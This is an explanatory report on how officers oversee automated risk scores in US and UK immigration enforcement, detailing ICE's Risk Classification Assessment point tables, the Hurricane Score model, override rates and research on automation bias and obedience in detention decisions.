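# Human oversight of automated risk scoring in immigration enforcement

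## What immigration officers decide with machine help, and what counts as oversight

Immigration and border agencies use software to help officers decide whom to detain, track electronically, arrest or stop near a border, and who may travel. Much of this software produces a risk score, which is a number or level that estimates the risk that a person will, for example, abscond (drop out of contact with the authorities) or offend. The agencies usually say that a human makes the final decision, an arrangement called human oversight.

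### The decisions, and what a mistake costs

In the United States, detention decisions are mostly made by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country. Its Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) recommends whether to detain or release a person newly taken into custody, how high to set a bond, and how closely to supervise the person after release. The Office of Inspector General (OIG) audits ICE's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS OIG's *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)* (2015) reported that ICE was tracking more than 1.8 million people in removal proceedings with a budget for 34,000 beds. Detaining someone who would have come to every hearing deprives that person of their liberty, and perhaps a job or a home, and fills a scarce bed. Releasing the wrong person can lead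 to a missed hearing, an unenforceable removal order, or a crime.

Releasing someone who then disappears is a much easier mistake to see than detaining someone who would not have disappeared. When a released person disappears, their file contains an officer's decision, but nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. ICE could have looked for indirect signs of unnecessary detention, but the DHS OIG found that headquarters did not evaluate how often people in detention later won their cases, or how often immigration judges offered bond to people ICE had refused to release.

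Electronic monitoring is the milder alternative, but it can still be a strain. Privacy International's *UK Justice and Home Affairs Committee publishes report on electronic monitoring* reports that the UK interior ministry (the Home Office) appears to use a tool whose automated harm score sets the minimum time a person stays on monitoring and determines whether they keep an ankle tag or move to a device they carry. In Medical Justice's *Annual review of GPS tagging in the immigration system, 2023*, people with the carried device said that it vibrates at random up to ten times a day. They have about a minute to scan a finger before they are in breach of bail. Too much monitoring puts people under this strain unnecessarily, while too little may cause the agency to lose contact with someone it wanted to keep track of.

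Software helps officers choose whom to arrest and where to find them. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes how ICE's ELITE extracts addresses from criminal records and warrants and turns them into leads. An outdated address can send officers to a stranger's home, and a missing one can leave a dangerous person at large. At the border, an unnecessary stop exposes a traveller to questioning and perhaps detention, while a missed one lets through the person the agency was looking for. Travel screening can lead to the same two kinds of error before the journey starts. In the EU's screening system for visitors who don't need a visa, the European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), a wrong refusal can make someone miss a funeral or lose a job.

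### Scores, recommendations, matches and alerts

Officers receive four kinds of output, and each leaves them a different task. One kind is a plain score, such as ICE's Hurricane Score. DHS's *Hurricane Score* describes it as a number from 1 to 5, with higher numbers meaning a greater estimated risk that a person on electronic monitoring would abscond. Officers still had to decide what a given score justified. ICE used the score from February 2019 until DHS listed it as retired in July 2026, as reported in FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026).

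A recommendation goes further than a score by naming an action, such as detain or release, which the officer accepts or rejects. Rejecting it is an override. An officer who sees only a score decides how much risk justifies detaining someone. When the system recommends an action, its designers have already set that threshold, and the officer may never learn what it is.

ICE officers can photograph a face or fingerprints with a phone app called Mobile Fortify, which sends the images to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the US border agency. According to DHS's *Mobile Fortify*, CBP's systems compare the images with existing records and return possible matches with biographic details. A match is a claim about who someone is, so an officer with a good independent source could check it on the spot, unlike a prediction that someone will abscond.

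*The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes surveillance towers that detect people, vehicles and animals near the border, identify which are probably people, and notify agents. These alerts direct agents' attention to what the towers flag, and agents have no comparable chance to review the rest.

All four can produce a false positive, meaning that the software wrongly flags someone as a risk or a match. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* cites a case, documented by the news site 404 Media, in which Mobile Fortify misidentified a woman twice. The number of false flags depends on the software and on the base rate, which is how common the risk or match is among everyone screened. For example, according to ICE's own figures, about 11 percent of the people who left its monitoring program in the 2010 contract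 year had absconded, compared with about 5 percent in 2012.

Suppose, with invented accuracy figures, that a score flags 80 percent of the people who would abscond and 20 percent of those who would not. Among 10,000 people at the 2010 rate, it flags 880 future absconders and 1,780 others, so one flag in three is right. At the 2012 rate it flags 400 absconders and 1,900 others, and about one in six is right. The software is identical in both years. (The base rate is slippery too. From 2011 ICE removed many compliant people from the program before their cases ended, and it did not count those who absconded afterwards.)

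### Written rules and learned models

Any of these outputs may come from business rules, a model that learned from data, or both. Business rules are if-then conditions that people write by hand. The Home Office uses them in Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for enforcement action. It explained the system to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator for data protection and freedom of information, during a dispute over disclosure. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), a rule includes or excludes certain conditions to suggest the next action to consider, and staff see the results in order of priority. The Home Office stressed that IPIC "is not trained".

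ICE trained the Hurricane Score by fitting a statistical model to the closed cases of people who had been on monitoring, so its weights reflect whatever patterns went with past absconding. People chose the data and the variables, including age and sex, but nobody wrote the weights themselves. An auditor therefore can't ask the person who wrote them for the reason, as they could with a business rule.

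Rule-based systems need no less oversight than systems that learn from data. A rule can give the wrong result in a case its author didn't foresee, and officers can read a rule only if the agency shows it to them. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts both kinds of system as automated decision-making in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

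### The agencies' case, and their assurance

Risk scoring was originally justified on humane grounds. In *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era*, Koulish (2018) traces the RCA to a 2009 ICE study. The hope was that risk assessment would curb excessive detention and make decisions more uniform. Similar tools had reduced pretrial detention in criminal justice. Decisions had often been arbitrary, and some of that arbitrariness persisted after the tool was introduced. A 2024 inspector general's report, summarised by the trade outlet HSToday, found that some offices completed the assessment for everyone they should, while others completed it for fewer than a third. Officers in areas with low rates, such as Houston, claimed that each field office could "do things their way".

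Consistency is valuable, but it does not ensure accuracy, because an office that treats similar cases alike can still be wrong about all of them. ICE told the DHS OIG in 2015 that the RCA's main goals were consistency, transparency and alignment with policy. ICE rejected some suggested performance measures because the tool was not meant to predict outcomes such as a judge's later ruling.

The tools are also meant to save time. ICE had thousands of monitoring cases to review, and the Home Office wants caseworkers to work on cases instead of searching for them. A tool that sorts records already in a database could plausibly save time, but inspectors found that the RCA did not. Officers had to ask up to 178 questions, which added 15 to 30 minutes to each interview, and at least two levels of review followed.

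Replying to a request for documents about IPIC, the Home Office wrote that "the final decision always rests with the caseworker", a line the ICO quotes in its notice. DHS described the Hurricane Score as one of many factors, and its ELITE entry stated that officers review and validate the output before they act. This wording matters in the United States because a 2025 White House policy applies extra safeguards to AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Froude argues that DHS uses the human reviewer to keep its tools out of that category. The argument fits ELITE and the towers, but it goes too far if applied to DHS's immigration tools in general, since the department labeled both Mobile Fortify and the Hurricane Score high-impact.

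Froude also argues, more fundamentally, that nobody can review an output independently, because the output presents only selected information and the reviewer cannot forget having seen it. That influence is hard to dispute, but it does not by itself disqualify a reviewer, since judges hear cases after reading probation reports. The important question is whether the officer is in a position to reach a different result, which can be broken down into things an outsider could check.

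### Five conditions for meaningful review

Review of a risk score is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority to override the score, has information beyond it, has enough time and competence to judge it, and faces no penalty for disagreeing. Such a reviewer would presumably disagree with the score sometimes, and for good reasons.

Sterz and colleagues (2024) give a similar list of requirements in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*: causal power (the ability to change what happens), epistemic access (knowing enough about the situation), self-control and "fitting intentions" (a real commitment to reducing the risks). The law firm DLA Piper lists authority, competence, independence, time and information. Under the UK regulator's draft guidance, as summarised in Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making*, the review has to come before anyone applies the decision to the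 person.

Authority means that the officer can enter a different result and have it take effect. A formal right to do so is not enough. When Polish job centres used software to sort the unemployed into three categories, advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

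Information beyond the score means evidence that could show the score is wrong, such as the case file, an interview or a phone call to a relative. Knowing what went into the score also helps. According to Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the Hurricane Score counted how closely a person was already being monitored, so closer monitoring raised the score, which could then justify more monitoring. An officer who did not know this would mistake the high score for new evidence.

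The time an officer needs depends on the question. Confirming that an address appears in a warrant takes a moment, but judging whether someone without a lawyer will come back in eight months takes longer. Competence requires knowing the law and the errors the tool tends to make, including those that result from base rates. Officers will find this hard to learn if their agency doesn't know it either. ICE did not train, test or evaluate the models behind Mobile Fortify, and its inventory entry for the app listed operator training as still in progress when the app was already in use.

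The last condition, that officers not face blame only when they override the software, is the easiest to overlook. Suppose an ICE officer, Reyes, has a man in custody whom the software recommends detaining. She has the power to release him and all afternoon to decide, and she knows how often such recommendations are wrong. She has read his file and phoned his sister, who confirms that he can live with her, a fact the form missed. Reyes puts the chance that he absconds at one in ten and thinks he should go home. But in her office, anyone who releases a person against the recommendation has to answer for it if that person disappears, and nobody has ever had to answer for a detention that the software recommended. She detains him because only releasing him could get her into trouble.

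The record will show that Reyes, a qualified officer, reviewed the case carefully and agreed with the software. But if the software had recommended release instead, she would have released the same man on the same evidence. Her decision followed the recommendation and the evidence made no difference, so the review was not meaningful, even though she met four of the five conditions.

How much a penalty sways officers depends on its severity. A mild one will tip only the close cases, and some officers will defy a severe one. The condition also doesn't exempt officers from giving reasons. ICE requires written justification for overrides while calling some of them "even desirable", and without written reasons nobody could tell a good override from a careless one. Scrutiny becomes a problem when it falls on only one kind of decision. According to HSToday's summary, the 2024 inspector general's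 report sampled cases in which officers had released people against a recommendation to detain, and judged the justification insufficient in 190 of 266. It is fair to audit these releases, but an officer who reads the report learns that releasing someone against a recommendation attracts auditors.

The five conditions leave out what Sterz and colleagues call "fitting intentions". An officer could meet all five and use overrides only to detain more people. An agency can provide time and training more easily than good will, so it makes sense to check the five conditions first. But meeting them does not guarantee a fair result or rule out automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

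### Understanding, overruling and contesting

Oversight involves three separate questions that are often conflated: whether the officer can understand the output, whether the officer can overrule it, and whether the person affected can contest it. The answer to one does not determine the answers to the others. For example, an officer can disregard a face match without knowing how the system produced it. An adviser may understand exactly why a rule produced the wrong result, but a manager may forbid the correction.

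A person may be unable to contest a risk score even when the officer understands it and can weigh other factors, because contesting depends on what the agency tells people outside it. DHS reported that officers using the Hurricane Score had sufficient training and could weigh other factors, but on appeals it selected the answer that law, operational limits or government-wide guidance precluded them. Mackler describes a tool that flags US asylum applications for extra scrutiny. Applicants do not learn of the flag, and officers need special authorisation before raising the software's findings in an interview. Unless an officer raises those findings, the applicant cannot rebut them, however well the officer understands them.

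The Home Office argued to the ICO that people who knew how IPIC ranks cases could make themselves look like a low priority. The man who had requested the documents replied that to game the system, people would also need to know the weight of each factor and be able to change the facts the system relies on. The ICO sided with the Home Office. It accepted that disclosure "would be likely" to harm immigration control, a lower bar than showing that it would, and it also had to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the public interest in secrecy. The man's objection still has force for factors people cannot change, such as their age or an old conviction. Hiding those factors does little to prevent gaming, and it leaves people unable to point out errors in their records.

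## How ICE's detention and monitoring scores are calculated

ICE's detention rules were secret as well, until five researchers sued for them. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, recount that the government first claimed to have no relevant records. In January 2017 the government settled and released the scoring rules, training material and internal memos for the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). With those files, anyone can work out what the RCA would have recommended for a given person between 2012 and 2015, when ICE used it to guide decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

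The RCA adds up one set of points for danger to the public and another for flight risk (the risk that the person absconds). It turns each total into a level of low, medium or high, then looks up the pair of levels in a table. Two earlier checks can change or bypass the table. ICE can adjust every part of this process, and the files show 19 versions. The three main sets of rules date from 2012, January 2014 and February 2015.

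### Before any points

An ICE officer links the person to any existing record, updates the criminal history and enters the immigration charges. If the Border Patrol or local police made the arrest, they have already done much of this, and the ICE officer reviews their paperwork. The RCA then fills in many of its answers from these records, so a mistake at intake affects the score.

Next the officer looks for any "special vulnerability" on a list of eleven, including serious illness, pregnancy, being a child's main carer, and having survived torture or trafficking. Under the 2012 rules, the RCA could not recommend detention for a vulnerable person unless the law required it or the person had returned after an earlier removal. It recommended "release" for those with low levels on both scales. For the others it returned "supervisor to determine", meaning it made no recommendation. These rules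 applied only if the officer identified the vulnerability. Officers had prompts for what to ask, but Evans and Koulish found no training in how to draw out answers about subjects such as sexual abuse, and no instruction to ask in private.

The second check is for mandatory detention. US law requires ICE to detain certain groups, such as people it is trying to deport for particular crimes. The RCA identifies them automatically from the immigration charges and recommends detention without bond, whatever their points. Evans and Koulish found that ICE had coded violating a protection order as a ground for mandatory detention, although Congress had left it off the list. They think the mistake may have affected thousands of people, who would have been wrongly told in their paperwork that they could not ask a judge for release.

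### Points for danger and flight

The public safety total comes mostly from criminal records. These were the main points under the 2012 rules:

| What the RCA counted | Points |
|---|---|
| Charge or conviction that led to the ICE encounter | 2 (low severity), 4 (moderate), 6 (high) or 7 (highest) |
| The same, if it was drunk driving or domestic violence | 7 |
| Other drunk driving or domestic violence offences | 7 for one, 11 for two or more |
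| Most serious remaining conviction | 0 to 7, usually less if older |
| Any further convictions | 1, 2 or 4, by number and type |
| Two or more remaining charges for violent crimes | 1 to 5, less if older |
| Open warrants for violent crimes | 5 |
| Past escapes or supervision violations | 3 or 4, or 7 for escape from a secure facility |
| Gang affiliation | 7 |

Traffic offences and drug possession were low in severity, assault was moderate, robbery was high, and intentional homicide was in the highest group. The RCA counted charges that prosecutors had dropped but not charges that had ended in dismissal, and the files contain no explanation for the difference.

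Drunk driving therefore scored as much as homicide. Evans and Koulish attribute this to enforcement policy, noting that the RCA left out the extra points when it set a detainee's security level. They argue that if the points measured dangerousness, they should not depend on what the score was used for. This argument is weakened by the fact that a drunk driver is much less dangerous in a cell than on the road. However, the files contain no evidence that drunk drivers are as dangerous as people who commit homicide in either setting.

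An officer could record gang affiliation on the word of an untested informant. In one training example, the correct answer was to score a man as affiliated even though he had distanced himself from the gang he was close to in his teens. ICE cut the factor to 5 points in 2014 and raised it to 9 in 2015. Nine points were enough on their own to produce a high public safety level and a recommendation of detention without bond.

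For flight risk, the officer gathers most of the information by interview. Ties to the community subtract points, so the total can fall below zero. In 2012, a final removal order with no appeal pending and three or more past departures under a voluntary arrangement each added 5 points. Most other factors added or subtracted 1 or 2 points, and a low flight risk level required a total of −5, so a person needed several community ties to reach it. Some facts counted on both scales. For example, drunk driving raised the public safety total and could also raise the flight risk total as evidence of substance abuse.

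### From two levels to a recommendation

For someone with no vulnerability, no ground for mandatory detention and no earlier removal order, the 2012 rules gave these results:

| | Public safety low (0 to 4) | Public safety medium (5 to 11) | Public safety high (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight risk low (−5 or less)** | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
| **Flight risk medium (−4 to 1)** | Supervisor to determine | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
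| **Flight risk high (2 or more)** | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain, eligible for bond |

In January 2014 ICE changed both the thresholds and the results:

| | Public safety low (0 to 3) | Public safety medium (4 to 8) | Public safety high (9 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flight risk low (−2 or less)** | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond |
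| **Flight risk medium (−1 to 2)** | Release | Supervisor to determine | Detain without bond |
| **Flight risk high (3 or more)** | Supervisor to determine | Detain, eligible for bond | Detain without bond |

The new rules were more lenient toward people with family and no criminal record, and mostly harsher toward people with a record. ICE raised possession of drugs other than marijuana from low to moderate severity, so one recent conviction for it ruled out a recommendation of release. It lowered the severity of some other offences, including petty theft and illegal re-entry.

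A person whom ICE holds without bond can still ask an immigration judge to set one, but often waits weeks for a hearing. Where the RCA did recommend a bond, it used a simple formula:

bond = $1,000 × (public safety points + flight risk points)

Someone with 12 public safety points and −3 for flight risk would get a recommended bond of $9,000. ICE told supervisors that the formula did not replace local practice. In 2015, ICE stopped recommending bonds, and from then on five of the nine combinations led to detention without bond, up from two in 2014.

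### One man under three sets of rules

Suppose ICE encounters a man because of a traffic charge, and he has a traffic conviction from three years earlier. He lives with his family, has been at the same address for over six months and has a lawyer. He has a US citizen child but is not the child's main carer; being the main carer would count as a vulnerability. He entered the country well before 2014, and no other factor applies to him.

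| | 2012 rules | 2014 rules | 2015 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current traffic charge | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Earlier traffic conviction | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| **Public safety** | **4 (low)** | **4 (medium)** | **0 (low)** |
| Lives with family | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Over six months at address | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| US citizen child | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| Has a lawyer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| **Flight risk** | **−5 (low)** | **−10 (low)** | **−3 (low)** |
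| **Recommendation** | **Release** | **Supervisor to determine** | **Release** |

In 2014 ICE gave him twice as much credit for his ties, but he still lost the recommendation of release, because it had lowered the top of the low public safety band from 4 points to 3. The 2015 rules restored it by scoring ordinary traffic offences at zero. (According to Reuters reporting that Evans and Koulish cite, DHS removed the release recommendation for everyone in 2017.)

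Small differences would also have changed the result. Without a lawyer in 2012, he would have scored −4, which is a medium flight risk, and the RCA would have left the decision to the supervisor. Since officers run the RCA at intake, many people will not have had time to find a lawyer. How he came to ICE also mattered. If both traffic offences had been past convictions unrelated to the encounter, they would have scored 2 and 1, and with a total of 3 he would still have been recommended for release in 2014.

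In 2015 ICE added the factor that changes the score most. Entering without authorisation after January 1, 2014 added 14 points for flight risk, because the Obama administration had made recent arrivals a priority for enforcement. With that entry date, the man would have had 11 points, a high flight risk, and the decision would again have gone to the supervisor. ICE meanwhile stopped counting any history of absconding. Recent arrivals may well have weaker ties, but a fixed date is a poor measure of that, because by early 2016 it applied to people who had been in the country for two years.

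### What the supervisor sees

The officer who runs the RCA records whether they agree with the recommendation and can add comments. A supervisor then makes the final decision. The review screen shows the person's name, country of birth, citizenship, age and case status, the results of the vulnerability and mandatory detention checks, the two risk levels, and the recommendation, including any bond. Icons mark a final removal order or a criminal history. Supervisors can view the individual factors behind the risk levels, but ICE does not require them to.

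In 2014, a supervisor reviewing the man's case would have seen a low flight risk, a medium public safety risk and an icon for criminal history. The supervisor would have seen the same for someone with equally strong ties, a drunk-driving charge and an old minor conviction, even though that person had 8 points and the man had 4. To learn that the man's medium rating was based on two traffic offences, the supervisor would have had to open the factors or find them mentioned in the officer's comments.

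A written justification is required only for overriding a recommendation. "Supervisor to determine" makes no recommendation, so the 2014 rules let a supervisor detain this man without explaining why. Under the 2012 rules, the supervisor would have had to give a reason.

Even a supervisor who opened the factors would not have seen everything relevant to detention. ICE's own training material acknowledged that the RCA omits threats to national security, how long someone has had lawful status, whether they came as a minor, and whether they qualify for a visa as a victim of crime or trafficking. It also leaves out whether the person's nationality makes removal unlikely, even though detention is supposed to secure a removal. For people with older removal orders, the RCA collected the reason they were still in the country but did not use it in the recommendation. Supervisors could click a link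 for a list of further factors to consider, but nobody had to record having done so.

### No evidence for the weights

Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the RCA's factors and weights, and for the evidence behind the later changes. The released files contained neither. An ICE guide describes the method as based on "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the files do not include an explanation of that standard. A validation study may still exist. According to Evans and Koulish, the settlement required DHS to certify that it had handed over everything on certain subjects, but the subjects they list, such as guidance on overrides, do not include validation.

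According to the files, ICE made the 2014 changes so that the recommendations would match the decisions its officers were already making and supervisors would have less to override. Adjusting the tool this way makes it a poor check on those decisions. ICE cited no evidence that people released as low risk had gone on to commit crimes.

ICE's stated goals for the RCA, such as consistency, may explain why it saw no need to validate the weights. But supervisors see a "risk" level on the screen, and they will naturally read "medium risk" as an estimate of what the person might do.

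### The Hurricane Score

DHS does not classify the RCA as AI, according to its chief AI officer at the time (Hysen, 2024, *AI at DHS*). It did classify the Hurricane Score as AI, so that score had to meet federal testing and human oversight requirements that applied only to AI, even though the decisions it informed were usually less drastic than detention. The Hurricane Score rated people whom ICE had already released into its monitoring program, which had nearly 200,000 participants in late 2024 (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024, *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants*). At periodic reviews, an analyst or officer entered details of the case and received a score from 1 to 5. The officer then considered whether to tighten or relax the monitoring.

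Hysen lists three of the inputs: the number of violations, the time spent in the program, and whether the person has a travel document. Other inputs included age, sex, and the current level of monitoring, the last of which creates the circularity that Mackler describes. Violations may have a similar problem, because someone who has to check in weekly has more chances to miss an appointment than someone who checks in monthly.

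DHS describes the model as "quasi-binomial", a type of regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In its usual form, such a model multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an input, such as the number of violations, and each b is a weight. A computer sets the weights so that the probabilities fit the closed cases as well as possible. ("Quasi" refers to an adjustment for how widely the data scatter, which affects the margin of error but not the probabilities.) DHS must then have divided the probabilities into five bands, but its inventory doesn't include the weights or the bands.

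According to the inventory, the score was tested before deployment, had an impact assessment and is continuously monitored. But Hysen says that his department's 2024 review, about five years after ICE began using the score, found that ICE was not testing it enough for bias. His team and ICE then compared scores with who had absconded, and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or nation of origin. He gives no figure for accuracy, and a score that was wrong equally often for every group would have passed this test.

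DHS entered "Not applicable" under "fail-safe", a way to limit the harm when a system goes wrong. But in the same entry, it warned that a false positive could lead to stricter requirements for someone on monitoring. DHS relied on officers to weigh the score against other factors, so protection against a wrong score depended on an officer noticing the error or giving the score little weight.

FedScoop reported no official reason for the score's retirement in 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, guessed that the score had not helped ICE as intended.

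### Retracing a score by hand

Both tools probably added up weighted facts, but an officer can redo the sum only for the RCA. If the man's earlier traffic conviction turns out to belong to someone else, anyone with the 2014 tables can subtract 2 points, see that he drops to a low public safety level, and conclude that the RCA should have recommended release. But if an officer learns that one of the violations behind a Hurricane Score of 4 was really a fault in the monitoring app, she cannot tell whether the score should have been 4, 3 or 2, because she does not have the weights and the bands. She could perhaps rerun the model with the corrected number, but she would still not know why a violation counted as much as it did.

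Publishing the weights would have let her calculate the score, but it would not have explained why any weight was chosen. The RCA is only somewhat better. Somebody at ICE chose its 7 points for drunk driving, but the files contain no evidence for that number. Outsiders can still compare the RCA's written rules with the law, which is how Evans and Koulish caught the error about protection orders. An outsider would have needed ICE's records of who absconded to find a bad weight in the Hurricane Score.

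## How often ICE officers overrode the detention recommendation

ICE recorded how often its staff overrode the RCA's recommendations. The reported rate was nearly 22 percent in the first year and 7.6 percent after ICE changed the scoring in January 2014. ICE has not published evidence that the RCA's weights have any predictive value.

ICE had changed the tool's rules to bring its recommendations closer to officers' decisions, so those two numbers don't show that its advice had improved. *The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) quotes the memo announcing the new rules, which promised a "decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations".

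Suppose the officers in one office would detain 80 of every 100 people they arrest, whatever the software recommends. If the tool recommends detention for 60 of those 80 and release for everyone else, the officers override it 20 times. Headquarters then rewrites the scoring so that the tool recommends detention for 75 of the 80. Now the officers override it five times, and the same 80 people go to detention. (Officers can't override "supervisor to determine" either, so a tool that abstains more often will also show a lower rate.)

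### Whom the officers disagreed about

An overall rate also does not show the direction of the disagreement. Koulish and Calvo obtained records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016 and measured how often the officer who ran the assessment recorded a disagreement, which they call dissent. Dissent comes before the supervisor's final override, so their percentages do not match the ones above.

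| Version of the RCA | Dissent when public safety risk was low | Dissent when it was high |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3, in use around the 2012 election | 32.6% | 17.8% |
| 6.3, in use from May 2015 | 20.3% | 1.7% |

(These come from the paper's regression tables. A worked example earlier in the paper appears to swap 20.3 and 17.8.)

By 2016, officers almost never objected when the tool rated someone as dangerous, but they objected to one in five low ratings. To find out how much of this gap came from the cases themselves, the paper uses a method that economists developed for wage gaps, the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition:

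gap = (x_low − x_high) × b_high + (b_low − b_high) × x_low

Here x is the average features of the cases, such as the flight risk level and the office's caseload, and b is how strongly each feature is associated with dissent. The first term is the part of the gap that comes from differences in features between low-risk and high-risk cases, and the second is the part that comes from officers reacting differently to the same features. In the later version, the first term accounts for 8.7 points of the 18.6-point gap and the second for 9.9. In the earlier version, they accounted for 10.2 and 4.7 points.

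Koulish and Calvo call the second part "punitive bias", a strong name for something the model leaves unexplained. It would also include the effect of any fact in the file that the officer knew but the model omitted. Someone with a low public safety level could still have a high flight risk and a recommendation to detain, so some of the dissent in low-risk cases may have been lenient.

The timing of officers' dissent is harder to explain by the facts of the cases. As the 2016 election approached, dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent while the scoring rules stayed the same. On Monday, September 26, 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump. Dissent in low-risk cases averaged 26 percent over the surrounding six weeks, but it reached 43.5 percent on Tuesday and 53.1 percent on Wednesday. The endorsement could not have made the people arrested more dangerous, though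 the effect was brief and those two days probably cover only a couple of hundred cases.

According to Koulish and Calvo, the Obama administration had expected its officers to be punitive and had designed the RCA as a nudge, a default that steers people toward a choice without forcing them. Officers could register their objections, and headquarters responded by changing the default. The 2014 memo put more weight on criminal records, which meant fewer low ratings. Koulish and Calvo conclude that officers could "reverse engineer the risk system through dissent". The evidence for this is good for 2014, because ICE itself gave the reason. It is weaker for the February 2015 changes, because they followed new enforcement priorities from the president and some were lenient, such as the zero points for traffic offences.

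### The day the tool stopped recommending release

ICE removed the milder recommendations from the RCA in two steps, bond in February 2015 and release in June 2017. DHS said in a statement published by Defense One (2018) that it had removed the release recommendation "to better align" ICE's processes with an executive order on border security that President Trump signed in January 2017. But ICE said in 2018 that the tool could still make recommendations on bond, according to Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention*.

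*Declaration of David Hausman* (2020), prepared for a lawsuit, analyses 20,433 decisions by ICE's New York City office. The software last recommended setting a bond on February 13, 2015, and did not do so in any of the 11,185 cases that followed. The share of people the office detained without bond rose from 60 percent in 2014 to 92 percent in 2015. The software may not account for all of the increase, since the number of assessments also halved that year under the new priorities, and the people ICE still arrested may have been harder cases.

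To isolate the effect of the 2017 change, Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used a method called regression discontinuity in time. It estimates the effect of a sudden change when there is no untouched group to compare with. The researcher sorts decisions by date, fits one trend to those before the change and another to those after it, and measures the gap between the two trends on the day itself. A simple version of the model is:

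released = a + b × days + c × after + d × (days × after) + error

"Released" is 1 or 0, "days" counts from June 5, 2017, and "after" is 1 from that date on. The main estimate is c, the jump on that date. If ICE officers had been growing steadily harsher since the inauguration, the change would appear in the slope b, not in c.

The share of people whom ICE released, outright or on bond, fell from around 10 percent to around 5 percent. ICE had also changed the tool on the same day so that it referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. From then on, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases.

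Before the change, officers rejected release recommendations well over half the time but almost never rejected detention recommendations. Hausman knew of no study in which criminal-court judges accepted detention recommendations so consistently. After the change, the tool recommended detention for many people whom it would previously have recommended for release or left to a supervisor. If officers had been judging each case on its facts, they should have rejected detention recommendations much more often, but they did so only slightly more often. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people.

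The study's data contain no nationality, race or other demographic information, so Hausman could not check whether the change hurt some groups more than others. ICE also changed the flight risk scoring on June 5, the day it removed the release recommendation, and the study cannot separate the effects of the two changes. The estimate would also include the effect of anything else that began that day, such as an instruction to staff. ICE was already detaining about nine in ten people before the change, so the software edit explains a large part of the drop in releases but very little of the overall level of detention.

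### Automation bias or obedience

Officers may have followed the new recommendations because of automation bias, trusting the output more than the evidence in front of them. They may instead have been obedient, having learned from the software that management wanted detention. Reyes, the invented officer who detains a man she thinks should go home, is an example of obedience.

In the national data, officers followed the tool when it recommended detention but mostly ignored it when it recommended release. This is already evidence against automation bias as the only explanation, because people who trust a machine too much should follow both kinds of recommendation.

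The New York figures are more informative. This table, drawn from Hausman's declaration, covers only people the RCA rated low risk on both scales.

| Year | People rated low on both | Tool recommended release | ICE released outright | ICE detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 151 | 56 | 62 | 44% |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 179 | 35% |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 29 | 76% |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 47 | 58% |
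| 2017 | 244 | 148 | 33 | 85% |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 | 97% |
| 2019, to September | 70 | 0 | 2 | 96% |

In 2017 the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, all of them by June 5. ICE released at most 33, so it rejected at least 78 percent of the recommendations. In 2016 it rejected at least 43 percent. ICE in New York had therefore probably become less willing to release people before the tool was changed, although the declaration attributes the change in decisions to the change in the tool.

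In 2018 the tool made no recommendation for 144 of the 163 people and left the decision to the supervisor. At least 139 of the 144 were detained without bond. Too much trust in the tool's recommendations can't explain these detentions, since it made none and gave supervisors only two ratings of "low" for each person.

Obedience to headquarters cannot fully explain officers' overrides. Between 2012 and 2016, officers often objected to low ratings even though the tool was meant to make ICE more lenient. They seem to have followed their own views or those of their local office. Researchers call this selective adherence, meaning that people follow machine advice mainly when it agrees with what they already believe. In 2017 the new administration wanted what many officers already wanted, so from then on it is hard to tell whether officers were obeying headquarters or following their own views.

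The software must have had some effect, since the national release rate dropped in June 2017, five months after the executive order. But it could have had that effect even if no officer believed its recommendations. Only overrides need a written justification, so before June 2017 an officer who wanted to detain someone with a release recommendation had to explain why. After that, officers never had to justify a detention, while releasing someone against a recommendation took extra work and risked a reversal. From these data, I think the same thing happened nationally as in Reyes's office, where officers were already inclined to detain and the software made detention the easiest choice.

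ICE could test these explanations by having a random half of its officers record a decision before they see the recommendation. If automation bias is the problem, that half should release more people than the other half. If officers are obeying management, the order should make little difference, because they know what the office wants either way. Researchers could also give officers old case files and ask for anonymous judgments that nobody at ICE would see. Officers who would release a person anonymously but detain the same person on the record are obeying management. Those who choose detention both times either favor detention themselves or have been influenced by the tool's recommendations. Researchers could distinguish these two groups by hiding the recommendation from some of the officers.

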